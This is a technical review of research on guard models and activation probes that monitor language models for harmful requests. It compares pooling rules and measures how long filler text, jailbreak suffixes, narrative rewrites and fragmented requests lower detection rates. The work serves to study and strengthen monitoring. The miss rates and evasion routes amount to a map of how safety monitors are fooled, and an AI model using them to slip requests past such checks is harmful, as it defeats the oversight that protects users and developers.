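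Wikipedia text hurt guard models badly, while visible filler barely affected retrieval, possibly because the retrieval question named the exact object to look for and a guard has to detect any kind of harm without a cue. Retrieval accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when statements in the same format as the target replaced the neutral filler, but guards' recall was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher when the filler was about the same topic as the harmful passage. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the guard sensitive to risk. It might instead make the guard more likely to flag any text, which could be checked by comparing false alarms.

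### From attention to the decision

Chen and colleagues measured attention inside six of the guards. Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, which compute separate sets of attention shares. The researchers added up the attention from the final position of the input to the harmful passage and averaged it over all heads and layers. As the texts grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the passage's share fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the guard. This fall was much smaller than the 128-fold increase in length, so the passage still received much more attention than an equal amount of filler. When copies of the passage filled the text, their combined share of attention was higher at 32,768 words than at 256.

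The next step in the chain is the margin between the two possible labels:

margin = ℓ(unsafe) − ℓ(safe)

where ℓ is the raw score that the model gives a label. A guard flags the text when the margin is positive. Filler lowered the average margin in all six guards, in several cases pushing many harmful texts below zero. Repeating the passage produced no consistent drop.

Attention, margin and recall all fall as texts get longer, so they would correlate even if length affected each one separately. The researchers therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities are related after the part of each that length predicts is removed. They used 48 data points, one for each guard at each length.

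| Relation | Correlation | Partial correlation, controlling for length |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the passage and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Margin and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention to the passage and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

These figures fit the proposed chain. However, the 48 points come from only six models, and some of the correlation may reflect differences between the models that don't depend on prompt length. A guard that attends more to harmful passages at every length may also have higher recall at every length.

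*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* measured, prompt by prompt, how much probability five small models lost on the correct answer in 126,473 retrieval trials. Attention to the relevant statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in this loss, while the logarithm of the prompt's length explained only 2% to 8%. The relation had a threshold. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the statement's share of attention in selected heads fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. If harm detection behaves the same way, a monitor could seem unaffected by filler up to some length and then fail abruptly.

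To test whether lower attention causes the misses or only correlates with them, Chen and colleagues also intervened on texts of 8,192 words or more. Six guards caught 47.8% of the harmful texts when they could attend to everything. Recall rose to 70.2% when they could attend only to the harmful passage and the chat template. When the researchers hid the passage and showed an equal amount of filler instead, the guards still flagged 24.0%, so shortening the input alone did not improve recall. The 24.0% also suggests that the guards flagged some of the original 47.8% without detecting the harmful passage.

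The second intervention increased attention to the passage in a small set of heads. Attention to harmful text is uneven across heads, and the top 5% accounted for 28% to 52% of it. To select heads that respond specifically to the passage, the researchers calculated

σ = (attention to the passage / tokens in the passage) / (attention to the filler / tokens in the filler)

and chose the 5% of heads that ranked highest most consistently across lengths. Multiplying these heads' attention to the passage by eight raised recall by 6.4 points. The same change in randomly chosen heads lowered it slightly. The selected heads therefore contribute to detection, but strengthening them recovered less than a third of what hiding the filler did.

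### What applies to a last-token probe

Probes usually read ordinary chat models, so it matters whether the loss of attention is specific to guards. Chen and colleagues ran the same texts through the general-purpose models from which developers had built the six guards. Much the same heads attended to the harmful passage in both, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.96 at 32,768 words. Attention was weaker in the general-purpose models, where the 5% of heads most focused on the passage gave it 1.7% to 5.7% of their attention, compared with 3.2% to 14.7% in the guards. The final position in a chat model may therefore receive even less from a buried request than it does in a guard. However, the comparison used the guards' input format, and a model might attend differently when answering a user.

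The layer a probe reads also matters. Most of the selected heads lie between 40% and 70% of the way through the network. McKenzie and colleagues' probes read layer 31 of 80, which is 39% of the way through. If the heads are similarly placed in Llama-3.3-70B, a last-token probe at that layer would read the activation before most of them had added anything to it. A somewhat later layer might work better for long prompts, even if an earlier one works best for short ones.

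Information about a harmful passage can survive even when the passage receives a smaller share of attention. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023), a theoretical and experimental paper, points out that a layer can learn to cancel the content of irrelevant tokens. The filler then shrinks the passage's contribution without obscuring it, and the network's normalisation steps can restore its size. A probe trained on long prompts might learn to detect this contribution. The recall figures for guards therefore can't predict a probe's recall, even if both lose attention at the same rate.

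Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a last-token probe may mainly detect an upcoming refusal, and refusals do not simply decline as prompts grow. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested AI agents on tasks padded with extra text and found that refusal rates shifted unpredictably with the length, type and position of the padding. Some models refused significantly more after a certain amount of padding. A probe that follows refusal could therefore produce extra false alarms on some long prompts and extra misses on others.

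Probes that pool scores from many tokens depend much less on the information that reaches the final token, but their pooling rule can dilute the scores of harmful tokens.

### Share, position and wording

Filler hides some passages more than others. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) mixed harmful and harmless online comments and asked Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B to list the numbers of the harmful ones. This task is harder than flagging a whole text, and it tests the models' written answers rather than their activations. Adding harmless sentences while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed made all three models find fewer of the harmful ones.

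Recall increased as the harmful share of the text rose from 5% to 50%. Ghorbanpour and Fraser report that performance peaked at about 25%, as measured by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless sentences. Above 25%, the models found a larger proportion of the harmful sentences but also mislabelled more of the harmless ones.

Recall drops in longer texts, perhaps partly because the models flag fewer sentences overall. When Llama-3 judged sentences one at a time, it labelled 71% of a hate speech dataset as hateful, although the true figure was 38%. In longer lists, it flagged close to the right number of sentences but often chose the wrong ones.

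Position affected detection too. In texts of 1,500 tokens in which a quarter of the content was harmful, the models generally did best when the harmful sentences came at the beginning and worst when they came at the end, though Mistral did slightly better with the middle than the beginning on two of the three datasets. For user prompts, the guards in *LongGuard* instead had higher recall at both ends than in the middle, and the gap grew from 6.7 points at 256 words to 30.9 points at 16,384. But at 32,768 words, recall for passages at the very end dropped from 55.5% to 31.3%. Harmful passages close to the last token can evidently still be missed, so a fair test of a probe would have to vary the position of the harmful passage.

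Implied harm was harder to detect than openly worded harm. Judging sentences one at a time, Qwen2.5 caught 86.6% of the explicitly offensive ones and 59.1% of the implicitly offensive ones. A similar gap appeared when the researchers mixed the sentences into 1,500-token texts. They compared explicit and implicit harm only at that length, so it is unclear whether the gap grows as filler is added.

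### Disguises that lower attention without adding length

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, found that a suffix added to a harmful request can draw attention away from the request, even in a short prompt. The attack they studied repeatedly changes the suffix's tokens until the model is likely to comply. The suffix always had 60 tokens, so the prompt didn't get longer during the attack. They divided the attention that the request received with the suffix by the attention it received without it. On Gemma2-9B, the median of this ratio across attention heads fell from about 0.8 at the start of the attack to about 0.3 at the end.

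The request also lost attention under an attack that builds a disguise around it, and under one that puts many examples of harmful compliance before it. Low attention at the last token therefore does not necessarily mean that the prompt's length diluted attention to the request. An experiment that adds a long role-play to a request would need harmless filler of the same length for comparison. Hu and colleagues don't show that lower attention is the main reason the attacks work, but they used the finding to design a defence.

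### Sharpening the model's attention

The defence divides the relevance values inside the model's attention by a temperature T below 1 before applying softmax. If one token normally gets e² (about 7) times as much attention as another, T = 0.5 raises the ratio to e⁴ (about 55). Across four models, the defence reduced the average success rate of attacks that had all previously worked to 51%. Answers to ordinary requests became slightly worse. A judge model preferred them to a reference model's answers 80.7% of the time, down from 83.2%. The method adds no computation.

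Sharpening attention favours the text that already attracts it, which may be the disguise. Hu and colleagues argue that the attack can fail in that case too, because the model attends too little to the harmful request and gives a harmless answer. That would protect the user but not help a last-token probe, which relies on evidence of the request.

Chen and colleagues sharpened only the heads they had identified as specific to harmful passages. At 32,768 words, the best setting raised the guards' average F1 from 40.2 to 56.2. A fixed temperature is unlikely to work at every length, since the sharpening needed to offset dilution grows with the logarithm of the length. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) addresses this in document retrieval by multiplying the relevance values by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the collection's size. In a chatbot, either method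 would change the activations that a probe reads, so the developer would have to retrain the probe and check that the chatbot's answers had not become worse.

### Splitting the text into chunks

Chunking splits the text and runs the guard on each piece, so a harmful passage makes up a larger share of what the guard reads at once. The whole text counts as unsafe if any chunk does. Chen and colleagues tried four chunk sizes with the same six guards.

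| Chunk size | F1 at 32,768 words | False alarms at 1,024 words | False alarms at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 words | 76.1 | 30.8% | 75.5% |
| 128 words | 77.4 | 24.9% | 57.7% |
| 256 words | 78.1 | 20.8% | 45.4% |
| 512 words | 77.5 | 16.6% | 34.9% |

Without chunking, F1 at 32,768 words was 40.2. Chunking greatly improves recall but also greatly increases false alarms, since each chunk can trigger one. F1 understates this problem because 58% of the test texts were harmful. In ordinary traffic, where almost every long text is harmless, flagging 35% of them would be impractical without a second check.

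False alarms might be even more frequent with real documents. The filler was Wikipedia text that guard models had already classified as safe, while real documents would include passages that these models wrongly flag.

To limit the drawbacks, the researchers added a lookup table that selects a chunk size or sharpening setting based on the text's length and whether it is a prompt or a response. If the first reading of the whole text labeled it unsafe, they kept that label.

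| Method, average of six guards | F1, all lengths | False alarms | Tokens processed at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original guard | 64.9 | 16.9% | 1× |
| Head sharpening | 76.4 | 21.9% | 1.8× |
| Chunking | 82.0 | 29.4% | 2.9× |

Most of the benefit came from chunking itself. Across five test sets, one fixed chunking setting raised the average score from 61.8 to 82.2, and the lookup table and other refinements brought it to 83.6. The gain was about 40 points for the two Nemotron guards but almost zero for PolyGuard, which already handled long texts fairly well. On two sets of long attacks, chunking raised average recall from 74% to 100% and from 65% to 81%, but these sets contained no harmless texts, so they can't be used to measure false alarms.

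A chunk boundary can also cut a harmful passage in two. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard that uses overlapping windows to reduce this problem, though the overlap adds delay. Developers can change the amount of overlap without retraining the guard.

Chunking the prompt would remove much of a probe's computational advantage, because the developer would have to run the large model again on each chunk. Scoring windows of the existing activations avoids the extra passes, but filler before the harmful passage may still have influenced those activations.

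Overlapping windows and smaller chunks would both miss a request whose parts look harmless separately. An attacker could scatter these parts across a long document and ask the model to combine them. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested whether models refuse such requests. Most models refused explicitly harmful requests even in long contexts, but they refused far less often when they had to reconstruct the harmful aim from fragments, and often even less as the context grew. Detecting these requests requires combining information from distant parts of the text, which chunking prevents.

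## Pooling rules compared on the same model

Attention pooling can copy several of the simpler rules. If its query is zero, every token gets the same weight and the result is the mean. If the query puts nearly all the weight on a token that appears only at the end of a prompt, the result is close to a last-token probe. But training may not find the best query, so only experiments that run several rules on the same model's activations can show which works best. In the three such experiments that included attention pooling, it was at most slightly better than the best simpler rule, and sometimes worse.

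### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules, more than anyone else, but their probes detect high-stakes conversations, which are not always harmful. One of their high-stakes examples is a plea from a coastal town that wants to gather evidence against a chemical plant dumping waste illegally. A good harm probe should not flag that request. A rule that works well for detecting stakes may therefore work less well for detecting harm.

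To create the training data, GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same subject and kinds of people. It then wrote something a person in each situation might say, in about 20 to 200 words of English, French, German or Hindi. The researchers removed ambiguous examples and those that relied most on telltale words such as "minor".

The researchers tested the probes on six collections that differed from the training data: chats involving harmful requests, conversations in which a model uses software tools, medical reports, doctor–patient conversations, social media posts about mental health, and multilingual prompts written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o labelled these too. When the researchers labelled a sample by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time but with one another only 78%, so the boundaries of the category are unclear even to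 people.

Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, with similar results. Attention pooling had the highest average AUROC on the development data, but softmax pooling scored slightly higher on the test data. The last-token probe did poorly throughout. Taking the maximum, or the maximum of rolling means, also worked less well overall, though both nearly matched the top three on the doctor–patient conversations, perhaps because single words reveal the stakes there. McKenzie and colleagues think that judging stakes usually requires the context of the whole conversation, which rules based on a few tokens miss.

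The layer choice may have contributed to the last-token probe's poor results. McKenzie and colleagues picked layer 31 using an early probe design, which Bajwa and Poesio describe as mean-pooled, and used that layer for every pooling rule. Since a last-token probe depends on the model's attention, it might have done better at a later layer.

Training data made more difference than the choice among the three best rules. Mean pooling did best with few training examples, while attention and softmax pooling needed more to catch up. In a summary of the work, McKenzie and colleagues report that adding 32 labelled examples from the kind of conversation being monitored raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 examples raised it above 0.97.

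The researchers also wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand. In one, the user asks for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people in the street. Prompts like this lowered the attention probe's score, even though the harmless part is only a few words long. The test does not show whether the harmless part changed the activations of the later words or only took some of the probe's attention weight. The researchers did not measure how often such prompts escape detection.

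### Probes against language-model monitors

McKenzie and colleagues also tested ordinary language models as monitors by asking them to classify the conversations. To get around refusals, they compared the probabilities of two fixed answers, "high-stakes" and "low-stakes", instead of letting the models write freely. Llama-3.3-70B reached an average AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.916 for the attention probe on the same model's activations. Another table gives 0.970 for the language model. The probes ranked conversations about as well as monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Almost all the monitors beat the probes on the mental health posts, and the researchers don't know why.

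Probes and monitors seem to make different mistakes, so combining them helps. McKenzie and colleagues ran a monitor only on the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, and averaged the two scores for those conversations. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor did as well when it checked 40% of conversations this way as when it classified all of them without the probe. This selection method relies on half of the test conversations being high-stakes, which puts the uncertain cases near the median. In ordinary traffic, most conversations near the median would be plainly harmless, and the researchers advise against using the method there.

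### Harmful answers to disguised requests

In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) ran a comparison that is closer to harm detection and includes disguised requests. They trained four kinds of probe on layer 48 of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 20,000 prompt-answer pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of chatbot answers labelled for safety. They then tested the probes on the model's answers under two attacks: AIM, a role-play in which the model plays an amoral character, and refusal suppression, which tells the model not to refuse.

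The test labels describe the model's answer rather than the request. A case counts as harmful if the model gave usable help and as safe if it refused or said nothing useful. Because both classes contain the same attacks, a probe can't succeed just by recognising the wrapper, as the sequence detector could in Doda's test. But the probes read the prompt and the answer together, so they may be detecting harm in the answer. Their results don't show that a probe could flag the same request before the model responds.

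The table gives recall and false alarms at a threshold meant to produce 5% false alarms. For the last two columns, the researchers fed answers from two smaller models through Qwen2.5-32B and scored them. The rolling maximum uses a window of 16 tokens.

| Method | AUROC, model's own answers | Recall | False alarms | AUROC, answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B | AUROC, answers from Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
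| Mean | 0.982 | 98.6% | 19.0% | 0.844 | 0.784 |
| Last token | 0.972 | 95.4% | 10.4% | 0.917 | 0.783 |
| Rolling maximum | 0.971 | 96.2% | 12.2% | 0.962 | 0.887 |
| Attention pooling | 0.965 | 96.8% | 14.5% | 0.935 | 0.722 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B (reads text) | 0.995 | 98.3% | 6.2% | 0.968 | 0.955 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B (reads text) | 0.996 | 96.8% | 5.6% | 0.978 | 0.916 |

Mean pooling had the highest AUROC on the model's own answers and attention pooling had the lowest, but the order is uncertain. By a standard approximation, an AUROC near 0.97 has a standard error of about 0.007 with 346 harmful and 483 safe test cases, and most gaps between rules next to each other in the ranking are no larger than that. Guan and colleagues also trained the mean and last-token probes for 200 passes through the data and kept the best version, but gave the rolling and attention probes a single pass.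 Attention pooling may have come last because its probe was trained less, rather than because the rule is worse.

All four probes produced at least twice as many false alarms as intended. The researchers set the thresholds on only 51 safe cases, where one false alarm adds about 2 percentage points to the false alarm rate, so small differences in recall between the rules mean little.

Both text-based monitors did better than every probe. One was Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on the same 20,000 examples, and the other was a guard model used without further training. At the threshold in the table, the guard model had the same recall as attention pooling and well under half as many false alarms. But it needed about 760,000 times as much computation as the rolling probe, provided the probe could reuse activations from the model that wrote the answer.

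The pooling rules differed much more on other models' answers. Mean pooling fell from first place to last on the answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the rolling maximum barely changed and led on both smaller models. This is possibly because the average activation reflects the style of the whole text, so an unfamiliar style can shift the score even if the harmful part is easy to recognise. The text from Qwen3-4B also included its reasoning before the answer, which may have made the harmful part a smaller share of the input. Guan and colleagues did not test either explanation.

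The rolling maximum also did better when the probes scored the large model's answers during generation. It caught 91.3% of the harmful answers and raised a false alarm on 1.7% of the safe ones. Attention pooling caught 82.4%, with false alarms on 4.7%, and the last-token probe caught 61.8%, with false alarms on 14.5%.

None of this settles which rule works best on long prompts. The inputs averaged 442 tokens, and Guan and colleagues limited them to 1,536.

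### When the last token does better

In some tests, the last token's activations outperform the mean across tokens. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) describes a detector for jailbreaks and for prompt injections, which are instructions that try to override those of the application running the model. At each of several layers, the detector finds the training examples whose last-token activations are most similar to the new prompt's and calculates the share that are malicious. It then averages these shares across layers. The training set contained about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious examples, including text and image attacks.

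The researchers compared the last-token activation with the mean activation over all tokens on two small models that read both text and images. The last token gave a higher F1 in three of the four combinations of model and input type. The exception was images on Google's Gemma-3-4B, where the mean reached 0.86 and the last token 0.83. In that case, using the last token missed all 140 injections from one source, while using the mean caught about three quarters of them.

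Azov and colleagues cite dilution as a reason to avoid the mean, but their results for text don't quite fit this. Dilution should mainly cause misses, and mean pooling gave false alarms on more than 80% of harmless text prompts with both models. A more likely explanation is that averaged activations depend strongly on a prompt's format and subject, which would make harmless test prompts look similar to malicious training prompts of the same kind. The threshold may also have transferred badly from validation to test data. Because F1 depends on the threshold, the comparison can't show whether the mean also ranked prompts worse.

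This result also comes from a different kind of probe, a nearest-neighbour detector, which responds to every large difference between activations, including those unrelated to harm. A linear probe can learn to ignore many of these differences. Mean pooling may therefore reduce performance more in Azov and colleagues' detector than it would in a linear probe.

Bajwa and Poesio offer a clearer comparison because they applied last-token, mean and attention pooling to three behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B. For high-stakes conversations, they reused part of McKenzie and colleagues' training data and one of their test sets. With logistic regression, mean pooling reached an AUROC of 0.774, attention pooling 0.755 and last-token pooling about 0.69.

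The ranking changed for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. On arithmetic questions, a last-token probe scored highest at 0.879, attention pooling was close behind, and the mean probes scored lowest. The answers in this dataset begin almost identically and differ only near the end, where the model either repeats the user's mistake or corrects it. Averaging dilutes that difference, but attention pooling can learn to give more weight to the tokens that show it. In one example, the attention probe put 38% of its weight on the word that repeated the user's claim.

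For deception, the method of fitting the probe mattered as much as the pooling rule. Mean pooling scored highest, at 0.722 with logistic regression. The last token scored only 0.571 with logistic regression, but 0.696 when Bajwa and Poesio instead used the difference between the two classes' average activations. Researchers who try only one fitting method could therefore mistake a poor fit for a poor pooling rule.

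### What determines the best rule

Where the evidence appears in a text explains much of the disagreement. The mean suits evidence spread throughout, as in many high-stakes conversations, and the last token suits evidence at the end, as in the sycophancy data. A harmful request buried in filler occupies one short stretch that could be anywhere, which should favour a rolling maximum or attention pooling. None of these four studies tested such prompts.

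The studies also define the last token differently. Bajwa and Poesio excluded formatting tokens, so for a high-stakes conversation their probe reads the end of the actual text. Azov and colleagues read the final position of the input. Zhao and colleagues found differences between the end of the user's message and the end of the template, so two last-token probes could rank differently against mean pooling only because they read different positions.

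How the pooling rules compare depends on input length, because mean pooling dilutes a harmful passage more in a longer prompt. Inputs in the tests by Guan and colleagues average 442 tokens, and a harmful answer of 200 tokens makes up 45% of an input that long. Mean pooling can therefore perform best in those tests and still fail on long prompts. A rolling maximum can also produce extra false alarms on long prompts that don't show up in tests on short inputs.

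Attention pooling also depends on the training data because the probe must learn how to weight the tokens as well as how to classify them. Bajwa and Poesio trained on 3,000 high-stakes examples, while McKenzie and colleagues used 8,000. Bajwa and Poesio's attention probe scored slightly higher than the mean on examples from the same source as its training data (0.996 versus 0.993), but slightly lower on unfamiliar conversations. They chose the layer using a mean-pooled probe, which may have favoured the mean. Still, the result is consistent with learned weights transferring less well than equal weights.

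A probe trained on short texts may never learn to weight harmful tokens heavily enough for long ones. If each harmful token gets 20 times the weight of a harmless one, a 50-token request among 150 harmless tokens holds about 87% of the total weight, so training on such a prompt does little to increase the ratio further. Kramár and colleagues found that attention pooling can fail on very long prompts.

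## Google DeepMind's probes on very long prompts and narrative disguises

The failure occurred with cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A probe with attention pooling missed 88% of these requests when a huge amount of code surrounded them. Kramár and colleagues then designed other pooling rules, and a probe using them missed only about 3% without being trained on any long prompts. The same probe missed 42% of short requests rewritten as narratives. Both tests used the same threshold, so the study compares the effects of length and disguise more directly than most.

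### Training data and test sets

Cyberattack requests are hard to tell from harmless ones because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions. The training set had 1,928 short attacks (under 10,000 tokens), 41 attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, and 1,206 ordinary harmless prompts. An overview in the paper also lists harmless security questions among the training data, but the table of training counts includes none.

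The probes read a layer halfway through the model. The researchers trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting values and kept the version with the lowest error on validation prompts. They also used these prompts to set the threshold. All of them were short, so neither the probe nor its threshold had been fitted to long prompts.

To make long harmless prompts, the researchers took real coding requests and added several related open-source code repositories before or after them. These prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit of about a million. They made long attacks similarly, placing a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository. The paper doesn't report results separately for the three positions.

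A separate test set contains short attacks rewritten as narratives. Other sets contain attacks that develop over several turns, attacks modified with publicly known jailbreaks, and harmless security questions and conversations used as hard negatives.

The number of long attacks in the test is unclear. An appendix lists 1,718, but according to the same appendix, 1,711 of the 2,147 available prompts, including those set aside for validation, contained requests from the short training data, and removing them left 436. The published miss rates fit a smaller set of 231 prompts, perhaps the test portion of those 436. For example, 3.03% is 7 of 231, 87.88% is 203 and 99.13% is 229. With 7 misses in 231, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5% to 6%, so a difference of a few percentage points between the best probes is weak evidence that one is better.

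### MultiMax and rolling attention

Both new designs first pass each activation through the small neural network described earlier, which turns it into a shorter list of numbers, yⱼ. They then use several heads, each with its own weights, and add up the heads' results. These heads are part of the probe and are separate from the language model's attention heads.

In a MultiMax probe, each head h scores every token with its own weights θₕ and keeps only the highest score:

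s = max over j of (θ₁·yⱼ) + … + max over j of (θ_H·yⱼ)

where H is the number of heads. Different heads can pick different tokens, so one might respond to the name of an attack and another to a request for working code. Adding filler can't lower any of these maxima unless it changes the activations themselves. *Speculative Probing*, which uses MultiMax as a baseline, likewise describes it as a way to prevent dilution.

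The rolling attention probe combines attention pooling with the maximum of rolling means. For one head, let sⱼ = θ·yⱼ be a token's score and wⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ) its weight. The probe calculates a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens,

rₜ = (wₜ₋₉sₜ₋₉ + … + wₜsₜ) / (wₜ₋₉ + … + wₜ)

and keeps the largest rₜ. By default it has ten heads. Tokens outside the window don't appear in the formula, so they can't take weight away from the request.

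Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 50-token request sits in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. Each request token scores +4, each filler token scores −1, and a request token has 20 times the weight of a filler token. Ordinary attention pooling gives the request only 0.11% of the total weight (1,000 of 900,950 units), so the prompt scores −0.99. The rolling attention probe scores it +4 because some windows lie entirely inside the request.

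Even a window with one request token and nine filler tokens would score (20 × 4 − 9) / 29, or about +2.4, while a plain rolling mean over the same ten tokens would give −0.5. A rolling attention probe can therefore behave much like a maximum. Its number of false alarms depends on how well it has learned in training to give harmless tokens low scores or low weights.

A developer can also train a probe with one pooling rule and use it with another. Kramár et al. tried several such combinations, including rolling attention probes that switch to MultiMax after training. He et al. later used the rolling attention probe as a baseline in their work on harmful requests, giving it activations from all layers instead of one.

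### Results on long prompts

The table shows the share of long attacks that each method missed and the share of harmless prompts it wrongly flagged. The Gemini models in the last three rows read the prompt's text and classify it according to written instructions.

| Method | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled linear probe | 99.13% | 0.5% | 8.20% |
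| Attention pooling | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.28% |
| Attention pooling, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 4.92% |
| Rolling attention (selected probe) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 11.48% |
| Rolling attention, MultiMax after training | 1.73% | 1.85% | 11.48% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 3.28% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 9.84% |
| Moving-average linear probe | 1.73% | 13.55% | 75.41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 19.67% |
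| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.42% | 0.2% | 13.11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.41% | 0.2% | 14.75% |

In the paper's results, attention pooling flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed most of the long attacks, which is the pattern dilution would produce. The paper, however, introduces MultiMax as a remedy for attention probes "overtriggering" on long prompts, meaning that they flag too many harmless ones. The results are a better guide than this remark, particularly since the same part of the paper later recommends MultiMax because it prevents dilution.

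The selected probe caught 97% of the long attacks while flagging 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, so very few of its detections can be due to code that happened to look suspicious. The activations of the harmful passage must have remained recognisable even with up to a million tokens around it. This result doesn't carry over to last-token probes, which the researchers did not include. Those probes rely on the model's attention, which weakened in much shorter texts in *LongGuard*.

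Low miss rates were easy to achieve if many false alarms were acceptable. The moving-average probe updates a running average at each token, weighting the new token's score and the previous average equally, and takes the highest value reached. About 97% of the weight falls on the last five tokens, so a few suspicious words are enough to trigger it. It missed 1.73% of the long attacks but flagged 13.55% of the long harmless prompts and 75.41% of the harmless security conversations. The 75.41% figure fits 46 of just 61 conversations, but the rate is too high for chance to explain.

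MultiMax had a similar problem on long harmless prompts, and doubling its heads from 10 to 20 raised its false-alarm rate on them from 7.76% to 82.14%. Each head takes a maximum over hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the probe adds these maxima, so more heads may push the total higher on any long prompt. The 20-head version flagged only 1.12% of ordinary short requests, so a developer who tested it only on short prompts would not notice the failure.

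The long harmless prompts come from ordinary coding requests, so they don't test whether a probe would flag a security engineer who uploads a large codebase and asks about its vulnerabilities. The false alarm rate for such users could be considerably higher than 1.23%, which is already high for a system that handles mostly harmless traffic.

Performance on long prompts also depends strongly on the threshold. In an alternative analysis, the researchers gave missed attacks a fifth of their usual weight when choosing thresholds. The selected probe's false alarm rate on long prompts fell to 0.37%, but it missed 9.96% of long attacks. Another of the best probes, which an automated search had found, saw its miss rate rise from 4.76% to 30.30%.

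### Training on long prompts

Attention pooling can handle long prompts when training includes them. It missed 1.34% of the long attacks when trained on long prompts, compared with 87.88% when trained only on short ones. The earlier failure therefore came from the weights the probe had learned. For a 100-token request to hold half the total weight in a 900,000-token prompt, each of its tokens needs about 9,000 times the weight of a filler token, far more than short prompts require.

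Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Most of the difficulty was in moving data. With short prompts, the researchers could load all the training activations into the memory of Google's specialised AI chips and train on the whole set at once. Activations from long prompts did not fit, so new batches had to be loaded continually from elsewhere. The researchers built a custom loading system that made training stable and increased chip utilisation about fivefold.

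Training a single probe on long prompts may be practical because probes are so small, but the computation adds up when developers want to compare many designs. Kramár and colleagues tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on those that score best. Training every candidate on long prompts would have required far more computation.

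AlphaEvolve started from attention pooling and arrived at designs that resemble MultiMax. Its final design takes both the highest and the lowest value of each feature across the prompt. The probe missed 4.76% of the long attacks and flagged 1.72% of the long harmless prompts. Although the probe itself trained only on short prompts, its results are a weaker test of generalisation than those of the rolling attention probe, because the search used errors on long prompts to decide which designs to keep.

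The exact benefit of training on long prompts is hard to judge because it's unclear how many prompts this probe was tested on. No whole number of misses out of 231 prompts gives its 1.34% miss rate, but 3 of 224 or 23 of 1,718 does. Several of its other error rates also don't match the test sizes used for the rest of the table, and a different member of the team ran its experiments. If the test used all 1,718 prompts, most of them would contain requests from the short training data, which would make the test easier. The improvement over ordinary attention pooling is far too large to be explained by an easier test, but the small advantage over the selected probe may not be real.

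### Results on narratives

The rewritten attacks are short, so dilution should matter much less. The next table compares them with plain short attacks and with attacks modified by known jailbreaks, such as adding a suffix. The last column gives false alarms on short harmless security questions.

| Method | Plain attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Narratives missed | Security questions flagged |
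|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled linear probe | 13.69% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 11.41% |
| Attention pooling | 9.98% | 2.40% | 43.39% | 10.07% |
| Attention pooling, trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 3.33% | 35.50% | 7.04% |
| Rolling attention (selected probe) | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 6.71% |
| Rolling attention, MultiMax after training | 8.12% | 3.58% | 22.97% | 12.75% |
| AlphaEvolve | 9.74% | 11.28% | 27.61% | 5.37% |
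| MultiMax | 15.31% | 5.17% | 44.78% | 4.70% |
| Attention pooling, MultiMax after training | 8.35% | 0.8% | 3.94% | 17.45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 14.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 10.64% | 33.87% | 6.71% |

Replacing ordinary attention pooling with rolling attention cut the miss rate on long attacks from 87.88% to 3.03%, but on narratives only from 43.39% to 42.46%. The miss rates for plain attacks and for narratives are each consistent with a set of 431 prompts, although the appendix lists 918 plain attacks. If the narratives are rewrites of the same 431 plain attacks, the selected probe missed 37 in their plain form and 183 as narratives.

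The difference fits the worked example near the start, where no pooling rule could make up for a disguise that lowered the token scores. Rewriting a request as a narrative changes its words, and the new words may score no higher than those in a harmless discussion of security.

The results for known jailbreaks fit this explanation. Mean pooling missed 70.48% of them, while attention pooling and the selected probe missed only about 2.4%. Many such jailbreaks add text around an intact request, which can dilute an average but has less effect on a probe that responds to the most suspicious part. Attention pooling and the selected probe even had lower miss rates on these jailbreaks than on plain attacks. The added text may itself raise the probes' scores, but checking this would require harmless requests with the same jailbreaks, which the test doesn't include.

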